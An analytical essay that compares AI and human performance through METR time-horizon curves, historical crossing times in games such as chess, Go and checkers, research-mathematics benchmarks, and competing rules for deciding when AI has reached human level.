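At the task length where their success rates cross, GPT-5 and people both succeed about 36% of the time. On one-hour tasks, GPT-5 was ahead of people even though it failed a third of them. This fits the view that AI passes people long before it is near-perfect, provided that METR's participants are a fair standard for human performance.

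The exact crossing point is uncertain even with these participants. According to another forum post, *how to game the metr plot*, METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. A few unusual tasks could therefore move GPT-5's curve.

The straight line in the formula is also an approximation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes, then got steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted through the whole range can have the wrong slope for long tasks, where the success rates of people and GPT-5 cross.

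### How Claude Opus 4.5 got a horizon of 444 billion minutes

If the two slopes are equal, the denominator is zero and the curves never cross, so whoever starts ahead stays ahead at every task length. If the slopes are almost equal, the curves cross at a very long task length.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope was about −0.40. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released shortly before, had a horizon of 440 minutes. The success rate predicted by the curves for an 840,000-year task is about four in a million for both people and Opus 4.5.

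According to the post, the number shouldn't be taken literally, because making Opus 4.5's slope steeper by 0.01 would cut its horizon from 840,000 years to roughly a century. The result still suggests that Opus 4.5 was more reliable, on average, than METR's participants at every length METR had tested.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's ordinary 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The 444-billion-minute estimate predates the correction and depends on a tiny difference between two slopes, so even a small change to either curve could move the crossing a long way.

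### The objection that METR's participants were badly paid to succeed

METR thinks that its human success rates are too low. Participants received bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. Someone stuck on a long task could often earn more by guessing or giving up and starting another. Kwa and colleagues write that the bonuses encouraged people to do this, and that it seemed to cause many of the human failures.

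This was a sensible way for METR to collect completion times from successful attempts, but it doesn't reliably show how often a determined professional would succeed. The problem is probably worst on long tasks, where giving up saves the most time. If so, people's true success rate falls more slowly with task length than the measured rate does, and AI's lead ends at a shorter task length.

The scoring also guaranteed that some people would fail. On seven machine-learning tasks, success meant reaching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so anyone below that average failed.

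The participants also lacked the experience people have in their own jobs. When METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. In one case, a maintainer finished in 20 minutes with full marks, while a contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1. Such differences in experience affect both how long a task takes and how likely a person is to complete it.

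The post tests the objection by supposing that people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. It leaves α_human unchanged and flattens the human slope to fit the 50% rate. The task length at which Opus 4.5's success rate crosses the human rate then falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The table also includes a stronger group, which succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks, and applies the same method to GPT-5.

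| Human success at 16 hours | GPT-5 crosses at | Claude Opus 4.5 crosses at |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's data | 4.5 hours | 444 billion minutes |
| 50%, assumed | about 30 minutes | 35.9 minutes |
| 80%, assumed | about 10 minutes | about 6 minutes |

With the stronger human groups, people's and Opus 4.5's success rates cross at much higher levels, about 77% on 35.9-minute tasks and about 90% on 6-minute tasks. A stronger human baseline therefore makes the crossover come later and closer to perfect performance.

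All three rows assume that people succeed at 93% of one-minute tasks, as METR's curve implies. If careful professionals succeeded at 99% of one-minute tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, they would beat Opus 4.5 at every length METR had tested. Opus 4.5 was ahead of people on all of METR's tasks, only on the short ones, or on none, depending on which human curve is right.

The post replies that these human scores are at least measurements, whereas METR's 50% and 80% targets have no known connection to what people can do. This is a good reason to compare AI with people, but it does little to support this comparison, because a plausible change in the baseline can reverse its result.

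### Why the crossing moves faster than METR's horizon

The human-relative horizon, the task length at which human and AI success rates cross, doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's usual measure, the 50% horizon, doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Most of that difference comes from the slopes of the curves. If both slopes stay fixed and AI improves only through a higher α_AI, each unit increase in α_AI adds 1 ÷ 0.58 to the logarithm of the 50% horizon. It adds 1 ÷ (0.58 − 0.39), or 1 ÷ 0.19, to the logarithm of the crossing, which is about three times as much. The same AI progress that doubles the 50% horizon every 6.8 months therefore doubles the task length at the crossing about every 2.2 months.

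Errors grow in the same way. If METR's estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon is wrong by a factor of two but its estimate of the slope is right, the estimated crossing point is wrong by a factor of about eight.

The post goes further and argues that the crossing will reach infinity on a definite date. It uses a hyperbolic curve:

H = A ÷ (T − now)ᵐ

H is the human-relative horizon, and A and m are constants fitted to the data. T is the date when AI becomes more reliable than people at every task length. An ordinary exponential curve has no such date, because it keeps doubling but never becomes infinite.

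The argument for a hyperbola is that AI's slope is gradually getting shallower and will eventually match the human slope. A statistical comparison gave the hyperbola a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. But according to the post, these weights are sensitive to which of the few models the comparison includes.

A commenter pointed out that the slope hadn't improved consistently. The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on its slope, with a larger ratio meaning a shallower curve. By the commenter's figures, the ratio was 3.5 for GPT-3.5, 5.5 for GPT-4 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so almost all the improvement had happened by GPT-4. The reply was that the trend among OpenAI's models was still statistically significant, though noisy. Extending the slope's trend in a straight line puts T at about 2029, roughly three years later than the hyperbola does.

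### Checking the forecasts against late 2026

The post's forecasts were made when the best models had horizons of a few hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours by March 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, and soon considered that forecast much too conservative.

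By then METR was running out of long tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but had measured human times for only five of those. METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's larger update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks far longer than the original ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated tenfold growth a year, which implies the same pace. If horizons had doubled only every 6.8 months since GPT-5, the best model would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026, not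 40.

The next table compares the post's forecasts with the crossing for a model with a 40-hour horizon, assuming the model has the same slope as GPT-5.

| Human success at 16 hours | Forecast date for AI to lead at every length | Crossing with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's data | 2 September 2026 | over 20,000 hours |
| 50%, assumed | 28 December 2026 | about 80 hours |
| 80%, assumed | 16 April 2027 | about 6 hours |

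The first forecast looks right for practical purposes. A 20,000-hour task is about ten years of full-time work, and on these curves both humans and AI would fail at least 99% of the time at that length. AI doesn't need to match the human slope to outperform these people at any testable length.

Against the middle group, AI would be ahead on tasks of up to two working weeks. That is close to what the post predicted, although it is impossible to check whether AI leads at every task length. The third forecast, about the strongest group, is more doubtful. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the slope stays the same, AI won't lead that group on 80-hour tasks until about autumn 2027.

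These crossing points are rough estimates. The 40-hour figure comes from a longer and more varied set of tasks than the one used for the human curve, and GPT-6 Astra's slope may differ from GPT-5's. A shallower slope of −0.41 would move the crossing point with the strongest group from about six hours to about two.

Models compare less favourably with people in newer tests of work that programs can't easily check. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

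Results also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and software, but horizons about 50 times shorter for operating a computer through its graphical interface. The developers of one such test attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. People seldom misclick, even in long tasks, so an AI that outperforms people at programming may still be worse than they are at using ordinary office software.

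### Whether people fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of why longer tasks are harder. Suppose that every minute of human work in a task gives an AI system the same chance of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord compared h to the half-life of a radioactive substance. A system with a one-hour half-life succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

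A similar rule applies to a task made of separate steps. If a system fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability q is

n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − ε)

which is about ln(1/q) ÷ ε when ε is small. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out, the horizon then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. A system can therefore be near-perfect at every step and still fail half of its long tasks.

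If people and AI both had constant failure rates, their success curves would both start at 100% and never cross after that, because whichever had the longer half-life would be ahead at every task length. AI would pass people at all lengths at the same time, when its half-life became the longer one.

METR's human data don't fit this model. With a half-life of 98 minutes, people would succeed at only about 0.1% of 16-hour tasks, but the fitted curve gives 22%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes a later analysis by Hamilton that uses a more flexible curve:

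p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the scale, and κ is 1 if the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found κ of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. These values are below 1, so the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on, especially for people. Ord accepted in 2026 that AI probably doesn't have a constant failure rate after all.

Zhao shows that these curves can't establish that people become less likely to fail as they work. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant. People's failure rate might still drop as they learn how a system behaves and correct earlier mistakes.

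Suppose that success halves with every 10 minutes of length on half of the tasks, and with every 1,000 minutes on the other half. Overall success is 75% at 10 minutes, 47% at 100 minutes and still 25% at 1,000 minutes. The failure rate per minute seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. GPT-5 always passes some two-hour tasks and always fails others, which suggests that METR's tasks vary in this way. A mixture of strong and weak participants could also make the human failure rate seem to fall.

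Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. An AI model can start again with no memory of its first attempt, but people remember theirs, so researchers would need several people of similar skill for each task.

Even this assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two AI models. When asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of material in the instructions. Nobody has done the same test on people, who may also find it harder to start a large job than a small one.

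### The human data that would settle it

A better human baseline would include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Participants should earn a good hourly wage and a bonus for a correct answer, with no reward for moving quickly to another task. They should also say why they stopped, so that researchers can distinguish people who couldn't solve a problem from people who got bored. A human baseline should also exclude AI tools, which participants could use on at least part of METR's original test.

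Researchers should assign tasks to participants at random. If the strongest participants take the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter and easier for people than they are. ErnestScribbler pointed out that this bias could change the doubling time. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler was still asking METR for the data to test this.

The most useful measurement would be the human success rate on 16-hour tasks, because plausible values range from 22% to 80%. Fifty attempts, each at a different task, would measure it to within about 14 percentage points, enough to tell 22% from 50% or 50% from 80%. They would take up to 800 hours, about a third of the time that METR's original participants spent. Success on short tasks also needs measuring. Two hundred attempts at one-minute tasks would be enough to tell 93% from 99%, and would take less than four hours.

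Researchers could then give AI the same tasks under the same scoring rules and compare success rates in each range of lengths. This would show where AI's lead ends without assuming that either curve is straight or extrapolating beyond the data. But the professional work required grows as AI improves. Fifty attempts at 40-hour tasks would take about 2,000 hours, and that doubles each time AI's horizon doubles.

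## How long AI takes to go from beginner to expert to perfect

METR compared AI with one group of professionals, but people's skill at most tasks varies widely. AI takes time to progress from a beginner's level to that of the best person, and more time to reach perfection. Crossing the human range took 49 years in chess and three years in naming the objects in photographs. The period between matching the best person and reaching perfection has a known end only in a few games that researchers have solved.

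### Is the human range narrow?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the human range of intelligence is tiny. He drew a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. People tend to picture a much shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky put the two people close together because their brains have the same parts and differ by a few genetic adjustments at most.

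If the work of building AI depends on this distance in brain design, AI should go from ordinary to brilliant very quickly. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex), Scott Alexander illustrates this with an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. It might then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts took the opposite side in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She used the history of particular skills to estimate how long AI takes to get from ordinary human level to Einstein's. In chess, Go and checkers, it had taken decades.

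People also differ more than their similar brains suggest. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a year of the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design. One possible reason is that harmful mutations appear in every generation. They are like breaking random parts of a machine, which usually makes it worse but doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. AI Impacts therefore thinks the spread of human ability is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress.

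Alexander tried to reconcile the two sides with an imaginary scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. It would spend most of those years in the human range, even though the village idiot is far smarter than any chimpanzee.

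Yudkowsky has since conceded that AI took longer than expected to get from the village idiot to Einstein, but pointed out that this took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Because the concession is only about time, the claim that people's brains are nearly alike could still be true, but it would be a bad way to predict how long AI takes to get from one level to the other.

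### Six crossings and how researchers dated them

AI Impacts has worked out when AI went from beginner to expert level at several tasks. The results depend on how "beginner" and "expert" are defined, and those definitions vary a lot.

| Task | Beginner level | Expert level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 800, in 1957 | Higher rating than any person's, in 2006 | 49 |
| Go | 30 kyu, the lowest rank, before 1987 | Win over the top-ranked player, in 2017 | more than 30 |
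| Checkers | Able to beat novices, about 1956 | World title, in 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | Able to beat a new player, in 1998 | Win over a strong professional, in 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people, in 2012 | Better of two trained people, in 2015 | 3 |
| Diabetic eye disease | None, since the first program was almost at expert level in 1996 | Level with eight specialists, in 2016 | 20 |

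Chess has the best data because its players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points in chess rating means odds of ten to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800 and the best person ever at 2882. Its date for programs reaching beginner level comes from a chart in a book by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find the data behind it. Its date for programs passing the best human is the year when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the top-rated person, was rated 2851. Another reconstruction, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts the crossing in 2005. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one short match doesn't show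 that a program is the stronger player overall.

The dates for Go are less certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were better than beginners by 1987 but did not determine when they first passed them. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017, but three games are weak evidence that it was the better player. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so the October version was probably better than Ke if the May version could win even 11% of its games against him.

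In checkers, the starting point is a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that the program played at beginner level partly from a rise in IBM's share price after the company showed it to shareholders. The end point is not entirely clear either, because the program Chinook won the world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six drawn games.

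Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, took the date when AI reached beginner level in this video game from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. That date is for the original game, while the 2018 win was in the sequel. DeepMind's AlphaStar won that match 5–0 against a player who finished about 13th in the year's championship standings, so it had reached a high professional level but not necessarily the top. Many observers complained that it won by giving commands faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right.

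The estimate of a short crossing on ImageNet is based on AI Impacts' tests of only five people. They chose how long to spend, and their scores ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* applies different thresholds to the same history. It treats the trained person's 5.1% error rate as average, twice that rate as beginner level and half of it as superhuman, so the crossing runs from 2013 to 2017.

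Researchers measure how well people and programs detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, by sensitivity (the share of diseased cases caught) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88% and 84%, so it caught more disease but raised about three times as many false alarms. Google's 2016 program had 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson describes the interval as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart, so AI can evidently also spend a long time just below expert level.

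### The same progress on four scales

A crossing can look sudden or gradual depending on the chart's vertical scale. The table shows the invented system whose odds of success double every six months, starting from an even chance at one-hour tasks. Its Elo rating is calculated as if the tasks were an opponent, and its time horizon is calculated assuming GPT-5's slope from METR's data.

| Years | Accuracy | Odds of success | Elo lead over the tasks | 50% time horizon |
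|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 1.6 | 90% | 9 | 382 | 14 hours |
| 3.3 | 99% | 99 | 798 | 243 hours |
| 5.0 | 99.9% | 999 | 1,200 | 3,840 hours |

All four columns describe the same system, but its progress looks different depending on the measure. Progress seems almost to stop when measured by accuracy, which rises by 40 points, then 9, then less than 1. It seems to accelerate sharply when measured by odds or task length, and it is steady when measured by Elo.

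The choice of scale changes how much of the chart the human range fills, which is what Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about. It doesn't change the date when AI passes a given person or the number of years between two fixed levels, because on the same tasks higher accuracy always means higher odds and a higher rating. Grace's dates are more useful than any chart here because they are in years.

Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best had a rating of 3558. On this scale, nothing special happened at human level. The same history looks abrupt if the measure is a program's expected score against the best human player ever. At 43 points a year, that score would have crept up from almost nothing to 1% in the first 30 years, then jumped to about 50% in the next 19. By 2020 it was about 98%. (These figures are rough,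 because programs and people have separate rating lists.)

Measuring skill in odds also helps explain why chess took 49 years and ImageNet only three. Going from a beginner to the best chess player multiplies the odds of beating any given opponent by about 160,000, or 17 doublings. On ImageNet, going from AI Impacts' untrained people to its trained one multiplies the odds of naming a picture correctly by only 4.4, or about two doublings. AI took 2.8 years per doubling in chess and 1.4 years on ImageNet. Winning a game and naming a picture aren't strictly comparable, but chess seems to have taken longer mostly because its human range is wider, and faster AI progress on ImageNet accounts for only a factor of two.

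### From average people to experts since 2022

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that language models passed average people on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022 and experts in 2025. It made this estimate by adding human groups to the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, treating each group as if it were another AI model.

| Group | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
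| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT-5, the strongest model in the data | 2.81 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

Top performers are as far above ordinary experts as experts are above average people. The lab expects AI to reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. At the rate of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, AI would take about a year longer.

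Most of the groups are based on only two to four human scores. The level for top performers is based on two scores of 90%, one from the best player of a game about guessing where a photograph was taken and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' level is based on three scores, including the partly guessed 89.8% for MMLU. One more good score could easily move the top level by more than the ten months that the forecast's interval covers.

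The lab also had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense, because with all 38, average people ranked above the experts. Average people had taken the common-sense tests, which are easy for them but have been hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams. A single scale works only when the same questions are hard for both people and AI, so these dates don't apply to tasks like reading a street sign or counting mugs.

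### Games with a known perfect strategy

In a few games, researchers have worked out perfect play, which gives the second interval an end date.

| Game | AI beats top players | Solved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 | 2007 | 13 years |
| Two-player limit poker | 2008 | 2015, very nearly | about 7 years |
| Chess | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating | no | at least 20 years so far |
| Go | 2017 | no | 9 years so far |

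For checkers, "perfect" here means never losing. Game theorists call the game's solution weak because it doesn't give the best move in every position that could arise. It also doesn't show how to beat a poor player as often as possible.

The 13 years measure how long it took to prove a strategy perfect. Chinook may have been playing almost perfectly long before 2007. Its six draws with Tinsley in 1994 are what two perfect players would produce. The best human checkers player may have been very close to perfect play, in which case the 13 years covered hardly any gain in skill.

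Poker is harder to solve because players can't see each other's cards. In limit poker the size of each bet is fixed, which keeps the game small enough to compute. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the University of Alberta's program Polaris was the first to beat a group of professionals by a statistically convincing margin. It narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and beat a team of six in 2008. In January 2015 the same university's Cepheus essentially solved the two-player version.

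Both programs learned by playing against themselves and tracking regret, which is how much better they would have done by always choosing a different action. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, if each side's average regret per hand is at most ε, its average strategy gives up at most 2ε per hand, even to an opponent who knows it exactly. In the worst case, Cepheus gives up less than a thousandth of the larger forced bet per hand, too little for anyone to notice in a lifetime of play. Researchers can calculate this worst case for poker without sampling any games, but for an AI accountant they can only run more tests.

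### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

The best chess programs may be close to perfect play, at least from the usual starting position. Leading programs draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to get a winner. But a draw between two programs doesn't prove that neither made a mistake, because both may have missed the same winning move.

Researchers found a serious weakness in Go programs years after the programs had surpassed the best human players. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until the ring could no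 longer escape.

People can learn to use the trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help during play. The same trick would rarely work against a Go professional.

In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: training programs on hand-made examples of the trap, training them through repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

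A program's rating comes from games against opponents who play normally, so it can be far above any person's even if the program badly misjudges some positions. This can't happen with the solved version of checkers, because its guarantee covers every opponent. Outperforming the best person on average is therefore a much lower standard than perfect play, even in a game with simple rules and millions of practice games.

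### Research mathematics has no 100%

First Proof, which tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, provides the nearest thing to a human baseline in research mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave ten such problems to four AI systems, and experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten. The best system solved six or seven by itself, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five.

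Nature reported in June that the AI systems had fallen short of top mathematicians. But the human score was 100% by design, because each problem came from people who had already solved it. No mathematician attempted all ten problems or faced the AI systems' 24-hour limit. A specialist in geometry might well have failed the problems on probability and computability. Abouzaid and colleagues had also tried the problems on weaker AI models, which solved none.

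By October, First Proof (2026) had tested five systems on ten new problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, combines several models and solved nine. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven for a total of $36. Each solved two more than in June, which could be luck with so few problems, but all ten now had a correct AI solution.

AI was also solving problems that no person had solved. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released 372 results on open problems on 6 October, of which 63% were full solutions and 27% covered special cases. By early December, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page lists a computer-checked version of the proof.

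OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, though the company had earlier announced 45%. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported that an AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, also 9%. These rates depend on who picks the problems and how hard they are, so they can't show how close AI is to perfect. Nobody has measured how many of the 4,000 problems a group of mathematicians would have solved in the same time.

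A single proof can still be perfect, and a program such as Lean can check every step. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's results. Of all the results, three had to be withdrawn and 14 needed repairs within days. AI has passed the best people on some famous problems while failing at most of the open problems it tries, as the early view predicts.

This comparison covers only finding proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues consider coming up with good conjectures and definitions at least as important, but they don't yet know how to test AI on that.

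### What carries over from games

The finding that AI spent decades in the human range comes mostly from games, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Practice makes a chess champion vastly better than a beginner, whereas on ImageNet the trained person had practiced on only a few hundred more pictures than the untrained one. Current models also cross many human ranges at once, because one model learns law, chemistry and programming together. On Barton's bookkeeping tasks, AI went from below the average accountant to above the best one within about eighteen months. For a new task outside games, a few years is a better first guess for the crossing time than forty.

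Language models seem to have passed through human level at a steady pace, as chess programs did. By Ho and colleagues' measure, the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line past average people and then experts, without the bend that a pause at human level would have caused.

The dates when games were solved are a poor guide to AI progress in other fields. Researchers could solve checkers and limit poker because the rules are exact and the games are small enough to compute. Neither is true of a doctor's work. In eye screening, AI systems still made errors after one had matched specialists. Google's program did so on stored images in 2016. Two years later, the first system to win US approval had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial with 900 patients, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. When another system went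 into use in Thailand, it matched specialists on the images it accepted, but it rejected between 8% and 39% of the images it was given, often because the lighting was poor.

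## Which rule should decide that AI has reached human level

Whether the eye-screening system in Thailand matched specialists depends on whether the images it rejected count as failures. The right way to count them depends on what the clinic needs, so more testing can't settle the question. Every claim that AI has reached human level involves a similar choice, and the common rules suit different purposes.

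| Rule: AI has reached human level when it | Best use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the average person | Things most adults do, such as reading a sign | Means little for work that needs training |
| Reaches a named percentile of people | Comparing many abilities on one scale | High percentiles need very large samples |
| Matches the average professional | Deciding whether to buy a service or hire someone | Depends on which professionals, and how hard they tried |
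| Beats the best person | Games and research | Depends on one person, who may have been lucky |
| Wins or ties half of blind comparisons | Work with no single right answer | Rewards presentation and hides how often the work is wrong |
| Succeeds at a fixed rate, such as 98% | Deciding whether to delegate a job | May be far above or below what people achieve |

When tasks vary in length, researchers can also look for the length at which the human and AI success curves cross.

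The choice of rule matters less when AI improves very quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best model in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) scored 7.8% in July. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that by September the model's successor scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Almost any rule would place the crossover between July and September.

### Ranking AI against a population

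Burnell and colleagues propose ranking AI systems against a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. They expect a system below the median on any faculty to struggle with some real work, and one above the median on all ten to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

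Few people would pass the middle test. If scores followed a normal distribution and any two faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. The test is therefore too strict for deciding whether a system is as capable as a typical individual. It is better suited to judging whether AI could replace a whole workforce, since an employer can hire different people for different strengths.

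The 99th percentile is hard to measure. A random sample of 100 people has only a 63% chance of including anyone from the top 1%, and it takes about 300 people to raise that to 95%. Even then, the result depends on the scores of roughly three people.

Burnell and colleagues considered requiring AI to match the highest score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. Luck also inflates the highest score. If 20 equally good people, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a 100-question test, the top score will be about 87% on average. If the best person is the standard, testing that person again on new questions would give a score without this inflation.

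Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the whole world's population as the reference. Their scale defines the difficulty of a question by the share of people, p, who would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2. The aim is to give each AI system a level for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. This would work even on benchmarks that no person has taken.

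Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. The model gets a question, along with the success rate and a description of a known group, such as 15-year-olds in an international school test. It then adjusts the rate for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

They checked the method by having models predict the success rate of all test-takers from the rate of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when assuming that the subgroup was typical. On TIMSS, an international test of school maths and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own rates, so the adjustment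 made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate.

Even the good result was on a much easier problem than estimating the success rate of eight billion people from a few school and online samples. Each subgroup was part of the larger group whose score the model had to predict, and everyone in that group had taken the test.

The data also didn't support a single base for every ability. The estimated base was about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, so only one person in 5,000 would correctly answer a level-3 attention question, compared with one in 130 for a level-3 knowledge question. For comprehension the base was about 1, so questions rated as harder were hardly any harder for people. Romero and colleagues propose recalibrating the scales. Until someone does, "level 3" will mean a different difficulty for different abilities.

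On a world-population scale, a task can also rank as difficult just because few people are trained to do it. Suppose one person in a thousand is an accountant, and a routine bookkeeping task is easy for every accountant and impossible for everyone else. The task is at level 3 on a base-10 scale, although a system that can do it is only as good as an ordinary accountant. The scale is better suited to abilities that nearly everyone uses.

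### Blind comparisons with professionals

Much professional work has no single correct answer. Two good lawyers may write different contracts, but a colleague can still judge which is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used such judgements to compare AI with professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses and film editors.

The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and the main results come from a subset of 220. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then read the instructions and ranked the human and AI work without being told which was which. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three graders judged each attempt.

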